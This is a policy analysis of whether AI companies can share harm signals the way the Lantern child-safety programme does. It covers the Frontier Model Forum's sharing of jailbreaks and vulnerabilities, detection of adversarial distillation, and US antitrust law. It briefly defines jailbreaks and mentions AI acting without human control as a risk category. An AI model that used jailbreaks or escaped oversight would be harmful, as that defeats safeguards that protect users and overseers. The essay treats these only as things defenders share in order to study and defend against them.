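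This objection applies more to scanning every message than to Lantern's account signals, which start from a suspicion about a particular person. The objection that no independent judge is involved is harder to answer. A company makes the accusation, other companies decide what to do about it, and the accused person may never learn of it. Requiring a court order for every signal would make Lantern too slow to stop someone who is moving a child from one service to another. But publishing the number of wrongful removals, as BSR recommended in 2023, would not slow investigations and would give outsiders their first measure of how often companies remove innocent people.

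## Can AI firms pool harm detection in the same way, and does antitrust law allow it?

Hardly anyone seems to have proposed Lantern as a model for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The closest thing to an endorsement is OpenAI's November 2026 announcement, *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, which links to Lantern's web page to support its statement that fighting online predators "requires coordination". That statement is about child abuse, not AI risks in general.

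People who want AI companies to share more warnings usually borrow from cybersecurity. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on hidden backdoors in AI models, recommends that the US Department of Homeland Security set up an information sharing and analysis centre. Banks and power companies already use such centres to warn each other about attacks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) includes such a centre among its options. It ranks information-sharing second in importance on its agenda but sixth for cost-effectiveness.

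Congress has already given cybersecurity information sharing an antitrust exemption, which makes it an obvious model for AI firms. But many people who misuse AI are customers with ordinary accounts, and Lantern has more experience with that problem because hackers are mostly outsiders.

### AI companies in Lantern

AI companies can also join Lantern, but its AI-related signals have so far come from other companies. Participants shared 5,641 of these signals in 2025, up from 327 in 2024, according to the Tech Coalition. The 2025 signals were all web addresses shared by social media companies. Most led to "undressing" services, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. They made up less than 1% of the year's signals, and a company can block them like any other link.

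An AI developer sees other evidence, such as a user's attempts to generate CSAM or the images the user uploads for editing. Lantern accepts AI prompts as signals, but the Coalition does not count them separately. In its review of AI-related signals, BSR expected minors to commit more of these offences, which would bring more cases under Lantern's special procedure for young offenders.

The Coalition promised a working group in 2026 in which participants that offer AI services would develop good practice for sharing and using signals. No progress report seems to have appeared. The clearest sign of progress is OpenAI's statement in November that it had begun taking part in Lantern. Lantern's web page had shown OpenAI's logo months earlier, so the company may have meant that it had started exchanging signals, not that it had just enrolled.

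With the Coalition's help, OpenAI is also sharing a classifier, software that estimates from an image's appearance whether it shows abuse. Unlike hash matching, it can therefore find new images. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's test on user-uploaded images, the classifier flagged 48% fewer images than OpenAI's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Each flag was therefore about twice as likely to be right. At fal, an early tester, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM.

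Smaller AI companies would struggle to build such a tool themselves. AI developers can use hashes of CSAM but, with narrow exceptions, cannot legally hold the material or train on it (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026, *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*). NCMEC helped OpenAI train and evaluate its classifier, which other vetted organisations can now use for free without handling the training images.

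### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

For dangers other than child abuse, the main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, set out in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

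- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that let someone defeat a model's safeguards. An example is a jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into answering a request it should refuse.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including information about who may be responsible.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human control.

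Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or designing tests. By February 2026, members had exchanged safety protocols, collections of jailbreaks and information about vulnerabilities, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity questions whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses.

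The results are hard to judge from outside. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) reports "concrete safety and security improvements" from the first year but gives no figures or worked cases. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, had already noted that few details of the arrangement were public. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies, but smaller developers remain outside. Lantern, by contrast, takes applications from any qualifying company.

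The agreement's threat category covers attacks on models, but it does not clearly cover a person who asks a chatbot for help with fraud or stalking, loses the account and opens another with a competitor. Lantern is strongest at dealing with this kind of move between companies.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since begun sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts at adversarial distillation by Chinese companies, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). In adversarial distillation, a company systematically queries a rival's model, against the rival's terms, and trains its own model on the answers.

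Suppose a laboratory spreads its queries over thousands of accounts at three AI companies. Each company would see only modest activity from customers who seem unrelated. If the companies compared network addresses, account details and hashes of prompts, they might find that the same questions came in the same order from the same network. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has recommended sharing roughly these details. Exact hashes would let the companies compare prompts without revealing the text, but the laboratory could defeat them by rewording each question slightly.

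### How close is the comparison?

| | Lantern | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed definition of the harm | Fairly settled for CSAM, looser for grooming | Three broad categories; the danger of a request can depend on who asks and why |
| Ease of fingerprinting | Hashes find known files and close copies | Rewording hides a prompt, and a capability has no fingerprint |
| Outside body to report to | NCMEC takes reports and holds hash lists | No single equivalent |
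| Commercial value of the information | Low | Often high, especially for unreleased models |
| Danger in sharing it | Mainly to people wrongly flagged | A leak could also teach attackers a working method |
| Published results | Yearly counts and selected cases | General statements |

Account signals are the closest match. If one company bans a customer who repeatedly sought help making a nerve agent, it could send the customer's email address and payment details to another company. The second company could look for a matching account and review the conversations under its own rules, as Block did with Meta's signals. Innocent people would face much the same risks as in Lantern, and perhaps greater ones, because a novelist or a chemistry student can have good reasons to ask alarming questions.

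In one respect, jailbreaks are easier to share than anything in Lantern. The receiving company can test the prompt on its own model, so it doesn't have to trust the sender's judgement or collect data about any user. It does have to keep the prompt secret until it has fixed the flaw.

Findings about dangerous capabilities have little in common with Lantern's signals. A finding that a new model can plan a cyberattack describes one company's product, and a competitor has nothing to match it against. Sharing it may also reveal how far ahead the company is. The competitor can use the finding to design tests for its own models, but sharing it for that purpose is closer to sharing research than to sharing signals.

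### Three cases under the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, so companies cannot defend them by pointing to their benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs harm to competition against benefits to it (Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*).

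Sharing the hash of an abuse image carries very little antitrust risk, because the hash contains nothing about prices or business plans and each company stays free to decide what to do with a match. The same is true of sharing most jailbreaks. The risk grows when companies exchange details of unreleased products, because they could use that information to avoid competing. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety, but only models already on the market. Felstead suspects that antitrust worries were the reason.

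Jointly banning a user is riskier, since an agreement among competitors not to deal with someone is a boycott. Some boycotts are illegal per se, but in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985) the Supreme Court largely reserved that treatment for companies that have market power or control something a rival needs to compete. A court would probably judge a joint ban on a child abuser under the rule of reason, and the ban seems unlikely to harm competition.

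Under Lantern's rules, each company decides for itself whether to act on a signal. The Tech Coalition presents this as a safeguard for users, but it also reduces the antitrust risk further by making a boycott harder to prove. A plaintiff could still argue that the companies had an unspoken understanding to ban anyone whom one of them named. Records of signals that companies reviewed but did not act on would be good evidence against that claim.

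Distillation is a harder case because the banned customer may be an AI company. If the leading US developers all cut off the same Chinese laboratory, they deny a competitor access to their products, which is much closer to the boycotts that antitrust law targets. It would therefore matter more here than in Lantern that each developer makes its own decision.

Keeping standards voluntary and letting members make their own decisions may not be enough to prevent a lawsuit. The Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), a project of the World Federation of Advertisers, set common standards to help brands keep their advertisements away from harmful content. It maintained that its standards were voluntary and that members decided for themselves where to advertise. In August 2024 X sued the federation and several advertisers, alleging an illegal boycott. The federation closed GARM within days,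 before any court had ruled, citing the drain on its resources. X had lost a great deal of advertising revenue and could afford to sue. Few people banned through Lantern have losses that large or the money to sue, but a large AI company cut off for distillation might.

Jointly delaying a model carries the most antitrust risk of the three. If several companies agree to hold back their next models until they have fixed a flaw that could help someone build a weapon, a court could regard this as an agreement to restrict output, which is often illegal per se. Even under the rule of reason, their safety motive might not help them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a justification for engineers' ban on competitive bidding.

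### Attempts to change the law

Cybersecurity companies had similar worries. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal antitrust law, found that some companies were reluctant to share information about threats because of legal advice. The agencies announced that antitrust was not "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". Their statement could not stop private lawsuits or claims under state law, so in 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which exempts the sharing of cyber threat information from antitrust law. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* recounts this history and argues for a similar law on AI.

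The 2015 Act is a somewhat insecure foundation because it expires unless Congress renews it. It lapsed for several weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress renewed it for a short period. Felstead described the exemption as in place in March 2026, but companies that rely on it have to keep checking that it has been renewed. Its scope is also disputed. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that it already covers relevant AI research, while Just Security says that it does not cover the new risks.

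There is also less general guidance than before. In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which described "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to harm competition. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. In 2026 the agencies asked for comments on a replacement, and several research groups, including RAND, urged them to address AI security. The agencies had still not issued such guidance when Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July.

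Their *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would create an antitrust safe harbour, a rule protecting defined kinds of cooperation. It lists six risks:

- theft, distillation or weaponisation of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran in a way that seriously threatens national security
- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
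- loss of people's ability to oversee AI or shut it down
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers
- weaknesses that allow unauthorised access to AI, if this creates one of these dangers or benefits one of the four countries

The list doesn't include child abuse or ordinary fraud, so the bill would not help Lantern or AI companies that share information about the accounts of people who generate CSAM.

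Companies could share information about the listed risks in good faith. They could also agree to delay or limit a model if they first notified the Department of Justice in writing. In court, they would have to prove that they acted for no other substantial purpose. The protection for information-sharing excludes boycotts, so companies could compare lists of suspected distillers but would be safest deciding separately whom to ban. They might argue that a joint ban is a limit on the "use" of AI, which the provision on delays covers, but that reading is untested.

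If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Would an exemption help safety or shelter collusion?

Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, has testified that its members took a "fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had "not had a conversation about how to counter it". This fits Bloomberg's report that they were sharing information to detect distillation attempts, and suggests that they had not planned a joint response. Meserole also said that the US lead over foreign models had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months, partly because of distillation.

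This testimony is the best public evidence that antitrust worries affect what AI companies discuss, but it comes from the head of an organisation whose members would benefit from an exemption. The Just Security article discloses that its writers also have a stake, having developed an earlier proposal through the Law Reform Institute and advised the bill's sponsors. It acknowledges that rivalry between the companies may also limit cooperation, and that existing law presumably allows some sharing already.

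One reason for caution is that distillation threatens the companies' revenue as well as national security. A joint delay could also benefit them commercially. If three leading developers each postponed a model by three months, none would have to fear that another would launch first, and customers would keep paying for the older versions. ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition policy, raised a similar concern about Anthropic's early-access partners for Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, warning that such a coalition could become "a front for an illegal cartel".

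ProMarket points to an existing safeguard, the business review letter, in which the Department of Justice gives its view of a plan before companies carry it out. Just Security objects that these reviews often take months, which is too slow for an urgent flaw. Under the bill, companies would have to notify the department of a joint delay but would not need its approval or have to wait for a reply, and the notice would stay secret. The department could ask a court to stop an abuse, but customers and smaller competitors might never learn of the agreement and so be unable to challenge it. Publishing a short summary of each notice after the danger had passed would make the exemption harder to misuse.

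Whether companies need an exemption also depends on what they want to do. Lantern's participants have shared more than two million signals without an antitrust exemption written for them. They come from many industries, while the Forum's members compete directly in a concentrated market and have more reason to be careful. Even so, antitrust law is a weak excuse for not warning a competitor about an account banned for seeking a nerve agent, and clear guidance from the agencies would probably be enough to reassure the companies' lawyers. Guidance could not protect a joint delay from private lawsuits, so companies that wanted to agree on a delay would need an exemption from Congress.
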